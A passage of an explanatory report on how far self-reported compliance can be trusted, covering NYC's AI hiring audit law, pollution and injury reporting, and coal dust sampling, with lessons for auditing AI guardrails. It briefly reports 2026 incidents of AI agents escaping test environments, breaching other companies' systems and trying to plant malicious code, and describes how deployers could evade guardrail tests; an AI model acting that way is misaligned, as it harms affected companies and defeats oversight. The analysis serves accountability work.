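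An employer with bad results would have reason not to publish them. The law requires employers to publish their ratios but sets no minimum, and a low ratio could help someone sue for discrimination. Wright and colleagues put the largest fine for not publishing at $547,500 a year. A discrimination case can cost far more, so under the rule that Kaplow and Shavell set out, such an employer would not publish.

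A longer search, reported in *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), found more audits but the same pattern. By early November 2024, it had found 116 audits in 44 reports. About 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies had audits that the search could find, although an industry report says that more than 98 per cent of those companies use software to manage job applications. Not all of that software would fall under the law. Many audits lacked data on the race or sex of some applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues showed that including those applicants could often push ratios below 0.8. The city keeps no public collection of audits, and some companies replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address.

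### Checking the city's checks

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, examined how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025. The city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary of the December 2025 audit. DLA Piper adds that the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

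This review rechecked the regulator's work and shows that a quick review of published documents can miss a lot. The potential problems concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, their data and methods, and how the companies had posted the results. The 32 companies came from lists compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group (Timko and Schmidt, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). Both reviews covered only companies that had already published something, so they provide no evidence about the much larger number of employers that had posted nothing.

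For those employers, the city relied mostly on complaints and received very few. When the Comptroller's staff tried to complain, 75 per cent of their test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. An operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer. Even with a better hotline, a rejected applicant would seldom know that a tool had scored the application, let alone whether the employer should have had it audited. Cunningham and Witt (2026), who practise at a law firm, warn employers in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* that violations often come to light only through structured reviews.

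The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and said it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations. However, Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up ways of finding violations that nobody had complained about. Without doing either, it has little basis for saying how widespread violations are.

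City & State (2026) reported in August that the city also relies on its own agencies to disclose which AI tools they use. A city spokesperson said the latest annual list contained a record number of tools, but a longer list could reflect better reporting, more tools in use, or both.

### How the agent incidents of 2026 became public

During 2026, AI agents broke out of test environments, got into other companies' systems and tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, traces the news of these incidents to independent research and to public statements by AI companies, companies whose systems the agents had breached, and government evaluators. Several jurisdictions already had mandatory reporting, but California officials said that one incident fell below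 the state's threshold.

AI companies disclosed some of these incidents themselves. But when an agent breaks into another company, that company may have records and may go public first, so the agent's operator has less to gain from staying silent. When a retailer's filter is off for a month, there is usually no outside company that could disclose the failure. The incidents are also weak evidence about ordinary deployers, since some began in developers' own tests. Nobody knows how many incidents remain undisclosed.

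### Missing checks and missing disclosure

Of this evidence, only the coding-agent figures show people turning off a check in ordinary use, and the measured figures come from a single company's product. The planted-command experiment shows a different problem, that a check can run and still fail. The 17 potential problems the Comptroller found are closer to a failed check than to one turned off, because the employers had at least published an audit.

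The empty entries in the AI Agent Index and the employers with no posted audit show missing disclosure. Some of those companies may also lack the checks, but nobody can tell how many from public documents. The old Langfuse records are also a case of missing disclosure, since the approval rules ran as designed but the log didn't show it.

Some figures do not show whether the checks work. A 97 per cent approval rate could come from careful people reviewing harmless requests or from people who approve everything. The few complaints in New York could mean that violations were rare or that applicants could not detect them. The list of known agent incidents does not show how often deployers' guardrails fail.

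To learn how many of the employers that posted no audit should have posted one, someone would have to examine how a sample of them use their hiring software. Wright and colleagues note that researchers have used similar independent evidence about air pollution to catch firms reporting false data.

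## How accurately do firms report their own pollution?

Studies disagree about how far firms' pollution reports can be trusted. In a Norwegian experiment, inspectors found violations at 54 per cent of the firms they visited, while self-reported forms from similar firms revealed violations at only 30 per cent. In the United States, economists found no clear sign that paper mills were understating their discharges. The Norwegian firms and the paper mills were reporting different things, and a false figure from a mill was riskier for the person who signed it and easier for others to check.

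### How a discharge report is made

Under the Clean Water Act of 1972, an American factory or sewage works needs a permit to release waste water from a pipe into a river or lake. The permit limits how much of each pollutant the site may release. In 2020 about 335,000 sites had permits, and about 60,000 of them had to measure their own waste and report the results on a form called a *discharge monitoring report*. These figures come from *Clean Water Act* (2021), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress.

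GAO's 1993 review, *Environmental Enforcement*, describes how a plant monitors and reports its own pollution. The permit specifies how often and where to take samples, and which laboratory methods to use. The plant collects the samples and either analyses them itself or pays a commercial laboratory to do so. Some measures, such as acidity and chlorine levels, change so quickly that staff have to test them on site. The plant enters the results next to its permit limits on a form, which it usually submits every month or quarter. It must keep the detailed records for at least three years.

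Under federal permit rules, a senior company officer, or a manager the officer has authorised, must sign a firm's pollution report and certify that it is accurate. Under the Clean Water Act, anyone who knowingly makes a false material statement in the report faces up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. Shimshack and Ward (2005) point out in *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance* that employees bear these criminal penalties, while the company pays the fines for excess pollution. A manager who falsifies a figure therefore risks prison to save the company money.

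The results are public, and the Act lets citizens sue a plant that violates its permit, often using the plant's own reports as evidence. This gives environmental groups a reason to read the reports, but it also makes it legally riskier for a plant to admit exceeding a limit.

### Falsified, mistaken and missing reports

A plant can falsify its results at any stage. GAO's 1993 review lists methods that officials had described. Staff can dilute a sample with tap water, or take it when the plant is releasing less waste than usual. A laboratory can record results without analysing anything, a practice known as "dry-labbing". The plant can also change the laboratory's figures before submitting them. Some methods are almost undetectable. Only a witness, for example, can expose staff who leave a sample standing until the pollutants break down and then log a false sampling time.

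The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which oversees the system with the states, told GAO that 16 criminal cases over falsified discharge reports concluded between 1989 and 1992. These cases generally began with anonymous calls or tips from disgruntled employees. At one small city's sewage works, two managers told workers to falsify laboratory results and the paperwork behind them. The state took its own sample, got different results and inspected the laboratory, where two employees confessed that the falsification had gone on for at least nine years.

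Most officials in the two EPA regions that GAO visited thought such fraud was rare, but few states were looking hard for it. Maryland was one of the few that routinely inspected laboratories. From 1989 it completed or began prosecutions in close to 30 cases of alleged laboratory fraud, which affected about 90 sites with discharge permits. One laboratory was handling samples from 60 sites with a single analyst, who invented results because he could not keep up. In another case, an inspector asked for records that did not exist, then watched the analyst go into the next room and start filling in numbers on a blank form.

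Maryland's inspectors probably found more because they compared reported figures with the records behind them, although the state's laboratories may instead have been unusually dishonest. In 16 of the 34 states that answered GAO's question, inspectors made this comparison only occasionally or seldom, even on visits where they took samples. GAO has since marked all its 1993 recommendations as implemented, but EPA never required state inspectors to take fraud training, and the laboratory accreditation scheme that followed was voluntary.

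Honest mistakes can produce the same wrong figure as fraud, for example if a technician calibrates an instrument badly or a clerk mistypes a result. Samples can also mislead when everyone follows the rules, because permit writers generally chose the sampling frequency by judgement, without calculating statistically how many samples would represent a plant's waste.

Missing reports are a separate problem. GAO found that, as of 2021, EPA's national database held complete limits and discharge data for only about 71 per cent of the permits that required monitoring. The share of permits with discharge data in the database ranged from 5 per cent in Wisconsin to 99 per cent in Florida. EPA most often listed plants as seriously non-compliant for failing to submit a report, but some of those plants had submitted theirs. If a state sent data with a code that the federal database didn't recognise, the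 database rejected the data and flagged the plant.

The same review reports that only two of the 17 states EPA had recently assessed met the agency's expectations for accurate and complete data. EPA assessed the states' records of their own inspections and enforcement by comparing them with a selection of files, so the result does not show that firms in the other 15 states misreported their pollution. GAO's finding on firms' reports was in some ways worse. EPA checked whether discharge figures were in the database but not whether they were right, and it had no plan to estimate how many were wrong.

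Some polluters never enter the permit system. Of the 38 states that replied to a GAO survey for its 1993 review, 25 had no programme for finding dischargers without permits, and many thought there were few to find. Kentucky taught more than 27,000 people how to spot them and identified over 200 between 1990 and 1992. All were small, but one furniture maker was knowingly releasing paint sludge and solvent into a ditch that drained towards a major recreational lake. Similarly, checking reports from an AI deployer's guarded product routes will not reveal an unguarded one.

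### The Norwegian experiment

A regulator can measure under-reporting directly by choosing at random which firms report on themselves and which ones it visits. The Norwegian environmental authority began doing this in 2007. *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations* (Telle 2012) reports the results, which also appeared in a journal in 2013. Telle helped design the experiment and calls it the first of its kind in environmental enforcement.

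The firms imported manufactured goods from Asia, such as toys, electronics and building products, which can contain hazardous substances. The authority identified 1,975 of them from customs records. It sorted the firms into groups by type, size and potential harm, put each group in random order and worked down the lists. This produced 534 audits between 2008 and 2010, 114 of them visits and 420 self-audits. The firms did not know they were in an experiment.

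Self-audits and on-site audits used the same form, which ran to about eight pages and covered the firm's knowledge of the rules, the substances in its products and its handling of hazardous waste. The firm filled in the form and posted it back in a self-audit, while an official filled it in at the firm in an on-site audit. In both cases, an official then read the completed form and decided whether it showed a violation. The form did not show which kind of audit it came from, but the office was small and the reader may sometimes have known.

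| Firms compared | Share with a violation | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| On-site audit against self-audit | 54% against 30% | 24 points |
| Told in advance of more audits against not told | 41% against 33% | 8 points, not statistically significant |
| Audited the year before against not audited | 26% against 41% | 15 points |

Visits were assigned at random, so the two groups should have had about the same number of violations. If the visiting officials found every violating firm, the self-audits missed about 44 per cent of them. If the officials missed some too, the true share is higher. The self-audits were still useful, since they revealed more than half of the violators that a visit would have caught.

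Telle calls this evasive reporting but accepts that some of it may have been ignorance. The authority had hardly enforced these rules before 2007, and an importer that has never heard of a restricted chemical will not report it. An official in the warehouse might also notice kinds of violation that a form doesn't reveal.

The letter announcing more audits seems not to have reduced violations. It reminded firms of their duties and warned that the authority might report serious violations to the police. Recipients had slightly more violations than other firms, but the gap shrank to 2 points once Telle allowed for the year and the type of firm. He suggests that firms expected a warning before any punishment, as was normal in Norway, and so had little reason to comply until someone caught them.

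Audited firms were much less likely to have a violation the next year. The likelihood fell by 28 percentage points after a visit and 12 after a self-audit, so just filling in the form seems to have helped. But about four in five audits were self-audits, so some of the improvement may have come from firms learning which answers caused trouble, not from better compliance. Telle still found a drop of 13 points after controlling for the type of the later audit, but that doesn't rule out this explanation.

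The trial is large enough to establish that self-audits revealed fewer violations. Telle's margin of error puts the gap between about 14 and 34 percentage points. But the trial is too small to show that announcements never work, because the adjusted result is compatible with anything from a 10-point fall in violations to a 14-point rise. The authority also did not record how serious each violation was, so the self-audits might have missed mostly minor violations or mostly serious ones.

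The bigger uncertainty is how well the result applies to other firms. The firms studied were importers in one country, answering questions about rules that were new to many of them rather than reporting instrument readings. Telle warns that a shift towards self-reporting could be devastating for compliance, but his experiment did not test what happens over several years when nobody visits any of the firms.

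### Looking for false figures in American reports

No comparable experiment exists for American discharge reports, so economists have looked for indirect signs of lying. Shimshack and Ward studied the monthly reports of 217 large pulp and paper mills from 1988 to 1996. They assumed a mill would report truthfully while an inspector was there. If mills understated their pollution the rest of the time, reported figures should have been higher in months with an inspection.

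Mills reported about the same compliance whether or not an inspector was present, and any difference was small and not statistically significant. This was also true when the regulator had recently fined somebody and mills might have had more reason to lie. Over the nine years, 99 of the 217 mills incriminated themselves by reporting at least one breach of their limits.

The test has some large weaknesses, and Shimshack and Ward admit that a secret, random check of the waste itself would be ideal. Inspectors had to discuss the visit with the mill's managers beforehand, so a mill could have cut its pollution for the inspection without the test detecting it. Many inspections also lasted only days, and some less than one, while the mills reported on whole months. A mill that told the truth about two days in June and lied about the other 28 would have produced almost the same monthly figure as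 one that lied throughout.

Shimshack later examined a wider set of discharge reports. A seminar notice, EPA's *The Accuracy of Self-Reported Pollution Data* (2012), describes three tests: the timing of inspections again, a comparison with government measurements of rivers, and a search for odd patterns in the digits. The preliminary results showed no strong evidence of strategic misreporting. The study was still a working paper two years later, when Alm and Shimshack cited it in their survey *Environmental Enforcement and Compliance* (2014), so it is weaker evidence than a finished study would be. The survey treats self-reported data as both promising and risky for measuring compliance.

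The digit test relies on *Benford's law*, a pattern in the first digits of many natural sets of numbers. The expected share of numbers that begin with the digit *d* is

log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*)

which comes to about 30 per cent for 1, 18 per cent for 2 and under 5 per cent for 9. The reason is that many quantities grow or shrink by percentages. A discharge of 100 kilograms has to double before its first digit changes from 1 to 2, but one of 900 needs to grow by only a ninth to reach 1,000. People who invent figures tend to spread the first digits too evenly, and an auditor can look for that.

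Many honest figures don't follow Benford's law either. Before applying the test, Beiglou (2016), in the thesis *Applicability of Data Driven Methods for Assessing Compliance of Wastewater Treatment Plants*, had to exclude measurements with a natural minimum and maximum, measurements that did not vary by at least a factor of ten, and series with fewer than 21 values. The test also misses some of the simplest frauds. If a plant dilutes every sample by half, all its results fall by half, and numbers that followed Benford's law before will still follow it. The test is good at catching invented numbers, like the Maryland analyst's, but is of little use against diluted samples.

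Missing reports could also hide pollution, since a plant might skip the form in a bad month. Shimshack and Ward found no sign of this, since neither high past pollution nor past inspections predicted which reports would be missing. Local governments that run air monitors have given more cause for suspicion. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) studied a monitor in Jersey City that officials allegedly shut down during a traffic jam in 2013. Its sampling rate was 33 per cent lower on days when the authorities had forecast bad air. Other research has found dirtier air on days when monitors are not due to run.

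### Comparing reports with the air

Checking firms' reports against independent measurements is more convincing than looking for patterns in the reported digits, and the US government already has such measurements for some toxic chemicals. American plants report their yearly releases to a public register, the Toxics Release Inventory, while the EPA runs its own air monitors. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the two. Plants had reported large drops in emissions, but the monitors did not always show a similar fall in the chemicals in the air.

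That is a reason to doubt the reported drops, though not proof that anyone lied. A monitor also picks up pollution from traffic and from businesses too small to report, so the air can stay dirty after a plant cuts its emissions. The inventory also accepts estimates where a plant has no measurements. A firm that switches to a calculation method that gives lower figures can report a large reduction without releasing any less, and may believe the figure it reports.

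Accuracy can also improve without a greater threat of punishment. Zahren, Iverson and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, used Benford's law to examine plants' reported lead emissions before and after EPA changed its rules. The figures seemed to become more accurate, although the chance of an audit and the expected penalty had apparently fallen. They call this a puzzle, and it is hard to explain if firms simply weigh the fine against the odds of being caught. Much of the earlier inaccuracy may have been carelessness.

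### What a guardrail log has in common with a discharge report

A deployer's statement about its guardrails is usually more like the Norwegian forms than the American discharge reports. The deployer describes its own conduct in a questionnaire from a customer or regulator, and the person who fills it in may not know which guardrails the engineers have switched off.

Criminal liability alone doesn't explain why the American reports look better, because Norway also prosecutes firms that falsify records. But a prosecutor has to show that a statement was false and that the person who made it knew, which is easier when the statement is a number backed by three years of laboratory records. A deployer that advertises "robust safety filters" has said almost nothing that anyone could prove false. Lying would be far riskier if a named manager signed a statement that a particular filter had checked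 99.2 per cent of requests in March, and the deployer had to keep the records. General laws against fraud and deceptive advertising already apply to deployers, but they don't require anyone to make such a statement.

Outside laboratories help because someone other than the plant holds a copy of the results, but they don't guarantee accurate reporting, as Maryland found. In Colorado, oil companies including Chevron used outside consultants who are now accused of manipulating pollution data, according to EHN's news summary *Colorado regulators find oil companies falsified pollution reports*. In the Indian state of Gujarat, auditors reported false readings for the factories that paid them. For a guardrail, the closest equivalent to an outside laboratory is the cloud company that rents out the filter. It has its own record of how many requests it checked, and it has less reason than the deployer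 to change the number. If the deployer runs the filter on its own servers, there is no such second record.

Guardrail logs are also private. Citizens can sue over a plant's discharge because they can read its report, but a customer whose chat went unfiltered would normally have to sue before seeing the log. Publishing coverage figures would let outsiders compare deployers and notice suspicious ones, but it would also give deployers the same reason to misreport that a plant has when its figures are over the limit.

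Outsiders can test guardrails independently, but the tests have gaps. Anyone can send a public chat assistant a few messages that its filter should block, much as an inspector samples a river. The result is evidence only about that route at that moment. EPA's experience also suggests a way to cheat. The agency sent laboratories test samples with known contents, and some officials told GAO they worried that laboratories were passing the samples to other laboratories and reporting the results as their own. A deployer that recognised the test messages could likewise send them through a better filter than its customers get.

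The most promising way to check past traffic is to compare the number of requests billed to a retailer by its model provider with the number billed by its filter provider. Retries and requests that need several model calls would make the comparison less exact, so an auditor would have to understand the system before accusing anyone. The bills are better evidence than the retailer's own dashboard because they come from companies that gain nothing from the retailer's claim.

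Employees may be less help in exposing misreported AI safety checks than they have been with pollution. Falsifying a small city's laboratory results for nine years involved two managers and the workers they directed, any of whom could have called the authorities. One engineer can turn off an AI guardrail by editing a line of configuration, perhaps without anyone else noticing. But software teams often record who made every change to their files and when, and that record can be better evidence than a colleague's account if the deployer cannot rewrite it.

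Digit tests would add little to a check of guardrail logs. A dishonest plant has to invent believable results for waste it did not test, but a deployer can copy genuine log entries from a month when the guardrail was on and change the dates.

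## How accurately do employers report injuries and hazards at work?

When a worker loses a finger in a machine, the injury may appear in the employer's log, an insurer's file and a hospital's records. The employer's log can then be checked against independent records, which is possible for few pollution reports. Researchers who compared such records in the United States found that employers' figures usually missed between a quarter and a half of the injuries they should have included, and in some comparisons more than 60 per cent.

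### From an accident to the national figure

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires most employers with more than ten workers to keep a log of injuries and illnesses, except in some low-risk industries. According to GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2009), about 17 per cent of private worksites had to keep one, but those worksites employed nearly half of the workers OSHA covers.

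Suppose a warehouse worker cuts her hand. If she needs only a bandage, the injury counts as first aid and the employer doesn't record it. If she needs stitches, the employer must log her name, the date, a description of the injury and the number of days she was off work or on lighter duties. A week at home counts as seven days, even if she missed only five shifts. Each year the employer posts a summary of the log at the worksite.

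The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics then surveys a sample of employers, who copy the figures from their logs. The Bureau scales up their answers to produce the official estimate. OSHA's *2023 Work Related Injury and Illness Summary* reports an estimate of 2.6 million injuries and illnesses in private firms in 2023. When GAO reviewed the system, the Bureau did not check employers' answers for accuracy.

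Many employers must also send their yearly summaries directly to OSHA. In a later review, GAO estimated that OSHA received summaries for only 35 per cent of the establishments that had to submit one for 2016. OSHA can see when a summary is missing, but it is much harder to find an injury that an employer left out of a log that looks complete.

### Matching the survey with insurance claims

The usual second source is workers' compensation, the insurance that pays injured workers' medical bills and part of their lost wages. Researchers match names, employers and dates to find out which injuries are on both lists. They then estimate how many are on neither, using a method called *capture–recapture*, which biologists developed to count wild animals. If the survey contains half of the injuries on the insurance list, it probably contains about half of all injuries, provided that being on one list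 doesn't make an injury more likely to be on the other. With *n*₁ injuries on one list, *n*₂ on the other and *m* on both, the estimated total is

*N* = *n*₁*n*₂ / *m*

Boden and Ozonoff (2008), in *Capture–Recapture Estimates of Nonfatal Workplace Injuries and Illnesses*, applied this method to six states, using injuries from 1998 to 2001 that kept people off work long enough to qualify for compensation. For Washington State, the survey represented 110,312 such injuries and the compensation system 200,254, with 104,664 on both lists. The formula gives a total of about 211,000, which implies that the survey caught 52 per cent of them and that about 5,000 were on neither list.

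Their main estimates also adjust for age, industry, type of injury and other factors, which changes the results only slightly. The last column of the table shows the estimates if an injury's odds of being on one list are five times as high when it is on the other.

| State | Share caught by compensation | Share caught by survey | Survey's share if the lists are linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia | 91% | 76% | 71% |
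| Minnesota | 65% | 68% | 53% |
| Wisconsin | 75% | 65% | 53% |
| Oregon | 77% | 56% | 45% |
| Washington | 93% | 55% | 52% |
| New Mexico | 67% | 51% | 37% |

The survey missed almost 340,000 injuries in the six states, or about 40 per cent of the estimated total. The true number missed is probably higher, because the lists are unlikely to be independent. The same manager may fill in both forms, and an injury that a worker never mentions will rarely reach either list. The lists then overlap more than they would by chance, so the formula underestimates the number of missing cases. If the lists are linked in the way assumed in the last column, the survey missed more than 610,000 injuries.

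An earlier study, *How Much Work-Related Injury and Illness is Missed* (Rosenman, Kalush and colleagues, 2006), found an even larger gap in Michigan. It compared the survey with workers' compensation records, matching individual workers who had been off work for more than a week between 1999 and 2001. The two sources together contained an average of 79,379 cases a year, and 61 per cent of them were missing from the survey. Adding an estimate of the cases in neither source raised the figure to 68 per cent. The compensation records contained about 35,000 cases a year at companies that had reported no injuries in the survey.

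Rosenman and colleagues also estimated that Michigan had about 869,000 work injuries and illnesses of all kinds each year, three times the official figure. This estimate is much less certain because they assumed that the survey missed minor cases as often as cases with more than a week off work. When they compared companies' totals from five databases instead of matching individuals, they found that the survey included about three-quarters of all cases. That method probably understates how many cases the survey missed, since it counts different workers at the same company as one person whenever the totals could overlap.

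### The dispute over the size of the undercount

The Bureau of Labor Statistics accepts that its survey misses injuries but has not settled on how many. Its paper *Examining the completeness of occupational injury and illness data* reports that matching studies estimated that the survey missed 20 to 70 per cent of cases, while other researchers considered the undercount small.

Part of the disagreement comes from differences between the lists. The survey samples individual worksites, while compensation records often cover a whole firm, so researchers have to work out which claims the survey should have contained. An injury that happens while a worker is preparing lunch may qualify for compensation in some states but does not belong in an OSHA log. An employer may also keep paying an injured worker's salary, in which case the claim shows no lost time. The studies could use only the more serious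 cases, which in some states made up no more than about a quarter of the injuries in the survey.

*An update on SOII undercount research activities* (Gunter, 2016) reports that in Washington the survey contained about 70 per cent of the compensation claims from 2002 to 2011 that it should have included. Researchers then asked 103 employers about 171 claims that seemed to be missing from a later survey. In 45 per cent of these cases the employer's log was wrong, and in another 15 per cent the employer had made a mistake on the survey form. In 35 per cent the cause was a difference between the survey and the compensation system. For example, the employer had recorded the injury but not as one with days off work, or had reported it in a way that prevented researchers from matching it to the claim.

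If about a third of the missing claims in the longer study had similar explanations, the real gap would be closer to 20 per cent than 30. But the interviews were not designed to represent all employers, and some of those mismatches may have been employers' errors. The comparison also leaves out injuries for which nobody claimed compensation. The evidence makes an undercount of only a few per cent unlikely, but Michigan's 68 per cent can't safely be applied to the whole country.

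Hospital records avoid many of these problems. Since 2015, employers under federal OSHA have had to report every work-related hospital admission, amputation and loss of an eye within 24 hours of learning about it, and every death within eight hours, according to OSHA's *Reporting Fatalities and Severe Injuries/Illnesses*. An amputation is harder to overlook than a sore wrist, which a manager can argue did not come from work.

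Abasilim, Forst and colleagues (2025), in *Employer compliance with OSHA requirements for immediate reporting of severe injuries*, compared employers' reports in Illinois with hospital data from 2017 to 2023. Employers reported only 39.7 per cent of the non-fatal severe injuries and 25.1 per cent of the illnesses, excluding COVID-19. They also failed to report 160 deaths. The reporting rate did not improve significantly over the seven years, so unfamiliarity with a new rule does not fully explain the underreporting.

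The results in Michigan were similar. *Evaluation of the characteristics of workers injured on the job requiring hospitalization* (Reilly, Wang and Rosenman, 2022) compared employers' reports with records from the state's 134 hospitals, matching workers' names, companies and injuries. According to CDC's *Nonfatal Occupational Injury Surveillance Data*, Michigan employers reported 44 per cent of hospital admissions and 42 per cent of amputations.

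### Why injuries go missing

Some employers hide injuries because a low reported injury rate can reduce their insurance premiums, help them win contracts and, under OSHA's voluntary programmes, help them qualify for relief from routine inspections. OSHA also used reported injury rates to choose which worksites to inspect, so an employer that left injuries out of its log could avoid an inspection that might have exposed the omissions.

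GAO surveyed doctors, physician assistants and nurse practitioners who specialise in occupational health. Fifty-three per cent had felt pressure from company officials to play down an injury or illness. More than a third had been asked by a company or a worker to give less treatment than a case needed so that it would stay out of the log. One practitioner described a manager who took an injured worker from one provider to another until one agreed that first aid was enough.

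Workers also have reasons not to report injuries. Two-thirds of the practitioners had seen workers who feared discipline for reporting an injury, and as many knew of worksites that required drug tests after an accident. Job insecurity may make this worse. *Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries among precarious and non-precarious workers in Sweden* estimates that under-reporting was 50 per cent higher among people in precarious work than among those with standard jobs. The study covered injuries missing from two registers, so it doesn't show how often the worker didn't report the injury and how often the employer didn't pass the report on.

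Bonuses for injury-free periods are harder to judge, because they could make people work more carefully as well as report less. In GAO's survey, 72 per cent of practitioners thought such programmes encouraged safe work, and more than three-quarters thought workers sometimes avoided reporting because of them. If a whole team loses its prize when one person reports a broken wrist, that person also faces pressure from colleagues. Among practitioners whom workers had pressed to play down injuries, 61 per cent knew of an incentive programme at a worksite they served, compared with 41 per cent of the others. This correlation is consistent with bonuses discouraging reporting, but does not prove that they do.

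Much of the undercount probably comes from honest confusion. Gunter reports that many employers interviewed across four states used their state's compensation rules to decide what to log, although OSHA's rules are different. Others counted missed shifts instead of calendar days, or left out injured agency workers they supervised. The people who keep the log may also not hear about every accident. In Illinois, the odds that an employer failed to report a severe case were about twice as high at weekends and on holidays, possibly because the person who knows the rule is off work.

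Illnesses that appear late can go unreported even when nobody hides them. Dust or asbestos may make a worker ill decades later, after retirement or a change of job, and the former employer may never find out. Even a doctor may not connect the disease to the work. Matching two lists through capture–recapture doesn't solve this, because the method cannot count cases that neither list had any real chance of including.

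Nobody has a reliable breakdown of the undercount by cause. The Washington interviews come closest, but employers had little reason to admit hiding an injury, and the interviews could cover only injuries that had already led to a compensation claim, so they missed workers who were too frightened to tell anyone. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has also tried a pilot survey of households, in 2017 and 2018, according to its timeline.

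### OSHA's audits of the logs

OSHA's own audits should have detected the problem if employers' logs miss so many injuries. Each year OSHA audited the records of about 250 worksites, a representative sample of some 130,000 in high-hazard industries. But a consulting firm that analysed the audits of records from 2003 to 2005 found that employers had recorded more than 90 per cent of the cases correctly.

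GAO's review gives good reasons not to rely on that figure. The inspectors drew a random sample of workers and looked for unrecorded injuries in their medical files, accident reports, absence records and compensation claims, but the employer supplied all of these. Interviews with workers were the only source that did not come from the employer. Inspectors interviewed workers in only about half of the audits, and usually spoke to fewer than the procedures recommended.

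The audits also came about two years after the injuries, when some workers had left and others had forgotten what happened. OSHA agreed to require interviews and to speed up the audits. A 2012 court decision then shortened the time OSHA has to penalise an employer for a missing entry, which makes a slow audit even less of a threat.

This does not prove the 90 per cent figure was wrong. The audits covered worksites with at least 40 workers in selected industries, and in Washington the largest employers reported the highest share of their claims. However, the audits could mainly detect employers whose records contradicted each other, and were much less likely to catch those that had kept an injury out of all their files or discouraged the worker from reporting it.

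### Coal dust: measuring a hazard

Coal mine operators have to measure fine coal dust before anyone becomes ill. The dust causes black lung, an incurable disease that can kill miners decades after they first breathe it in. For most of the past half-century, operators sampled the air themselves with a pump that drew it through a small filter, and they controlled where the pump was placed. They then mailed the filter to the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), the federal mine inspectorate, which weighed the dust.

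In 1991 the Labor Department accused operators of more than 800 mines of tampering with dust samples. Thousands of the filters had a pale spot in the middle, which officials took as a sign that somebody had blown or knocked dust off. The operators replied that a dropped or badly handled filter could look the same.

In a test case against Keystone Coal Mining, the judge ruled that the department had not proved tampering. A review commission agreed, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision in 1998, which effectively ended the campaign. Fraud did occur in that period. Peabody Coal pleaded guilty in 1991 to criminal charges over false dust samples. But a pale spot could have an innocent cause, as could an odd pattern of digits in a discharge report.

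MSHA changed how dust is measured with a 2014 rule. Since 2016, miners in the dustiest underground jobs have had to wear a *continuous personal dust monitor* during required sampling. The device weighs the dust as it collects, shows the miner the reading during the shift, and stores the results electronically, so nobody has to mail a filter to a laboratory. The rule also lowered the main dust limit from 2.0 to 1.5 milligrams per cubic metre of air.

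A monitor like this makes it much harder to remove dust from a sample after the shift, and it lets miners notice a reading that seems too low. But the reading is useful only if the device is in the right place, since even an accurate monitor will record clean air if it is kept in a clean room.

Prosecutors in Kentucky alleged this kind of cheating at two mines owned by Armstrong Coal. After miners tipped off the authorities, federal inspectors made several special visits between 2014 and 2017. A grand jury charged eight company officials in July 2018, and prosecutors added a ninth person the next year. According to Louisville Public Media (2019), the indictment alleged that the defendants invented test results, put monitors in clean rooms instead of workplaces and submitted samples from days when the mine was closed.

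None of the nine was convicted of a felony. Five made plea agreements that avoided felony charges, according to Click2Houston's *4 ex coal mine officials cleared in Kentucky fraud trial* (2021). WHAS11's *Former Kentucky coal company execs found not guilty in criminal fraud case* reports that a jury acquitted the other four in November 2021 after about two hours. Their lawyers had argued that the men took no part in rigging dust pumps and had not explicitly ordered anyone to break the rules.

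The acquittal of those four men did not establish that the mines' samples were accurate, because prosecutors also had to prove what each manager knew. The company was bankrupt by then.

The Justice Department's *Coal Company and Agent Sentenced for Submitting False Coal Dust Sampling* describes another Kentucky case, in which a court did sentence Black Diamond Coal and its dust examiner, Walter Perkins, for submitting false samples. Perkins was also sentenced for lying to investigators. These cases show that false sampling continued long after 1991, but prosecutions are too rare to establish how common it was.

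### What a deployer's low numbers mean

A deployer that reports few incidents may have a safe system, or its staff and customers may not be reporting what goes wrong. Suppose the retailer with the support agent logs 40 wrongful refunds in a year, card companies and banks have 30 in their own records of disputed payments, and 12 appear in both. The capture–recapture formula gives an estimated total of 40 × 30 / 12 = 100 incidents, so the retailer logged roughly 40 per cent of them.

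That estimate would be too low if both lists tended to miss the same incidents. A complaints form on the retailer's own website would therefore be a poor second source, since a complaint from a customer who gives up on the form never reaches the log either. Some harms would be on neither list, much like cancers that appear after retirement. For example, a customer who gets plausible but wrong advice from the agent may never find out it was wrong.

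Block rates are even harder to interpret. If the retailer's filter blocks five requests per thousand in January and one in February, customers may have sent fewer harmful requests, an engineer may have loosened the threshold, or a new app may be sending traffic around the filter. An outside reviewer could tell these apart by reading a random sample of all the requests that reached the agent, including those that the filter allowed or that bypassed it. The sample has to come from live traffic, because a deployer could otherwise supply records from its test system, much as a mine could hang its dust monitor in a clean room.

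Employers can keep an injury out of the log by classifying the treatment as first aid. A deployer can similarly classify a leak of personal data as a "customer service issue", so an auditor should look at the raw complaints as well as the cases the deployer has labelled as incidents.

Customers and regulators also need to be careful about rewarding low counts. A software team that loses its bonus whenever someone reports an agent's mistake has the same reason to keep quiet as a factory crew competing for a safety prize. A rising count may be a good sign if the deployer has just made reporting easier. Researchers face this problem when they study safety inspections, including random ones in California, because an inspected firm may record more injuries simply by keeping a better log.

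## Do audit privilege and reduced penalties bring more violations to light?

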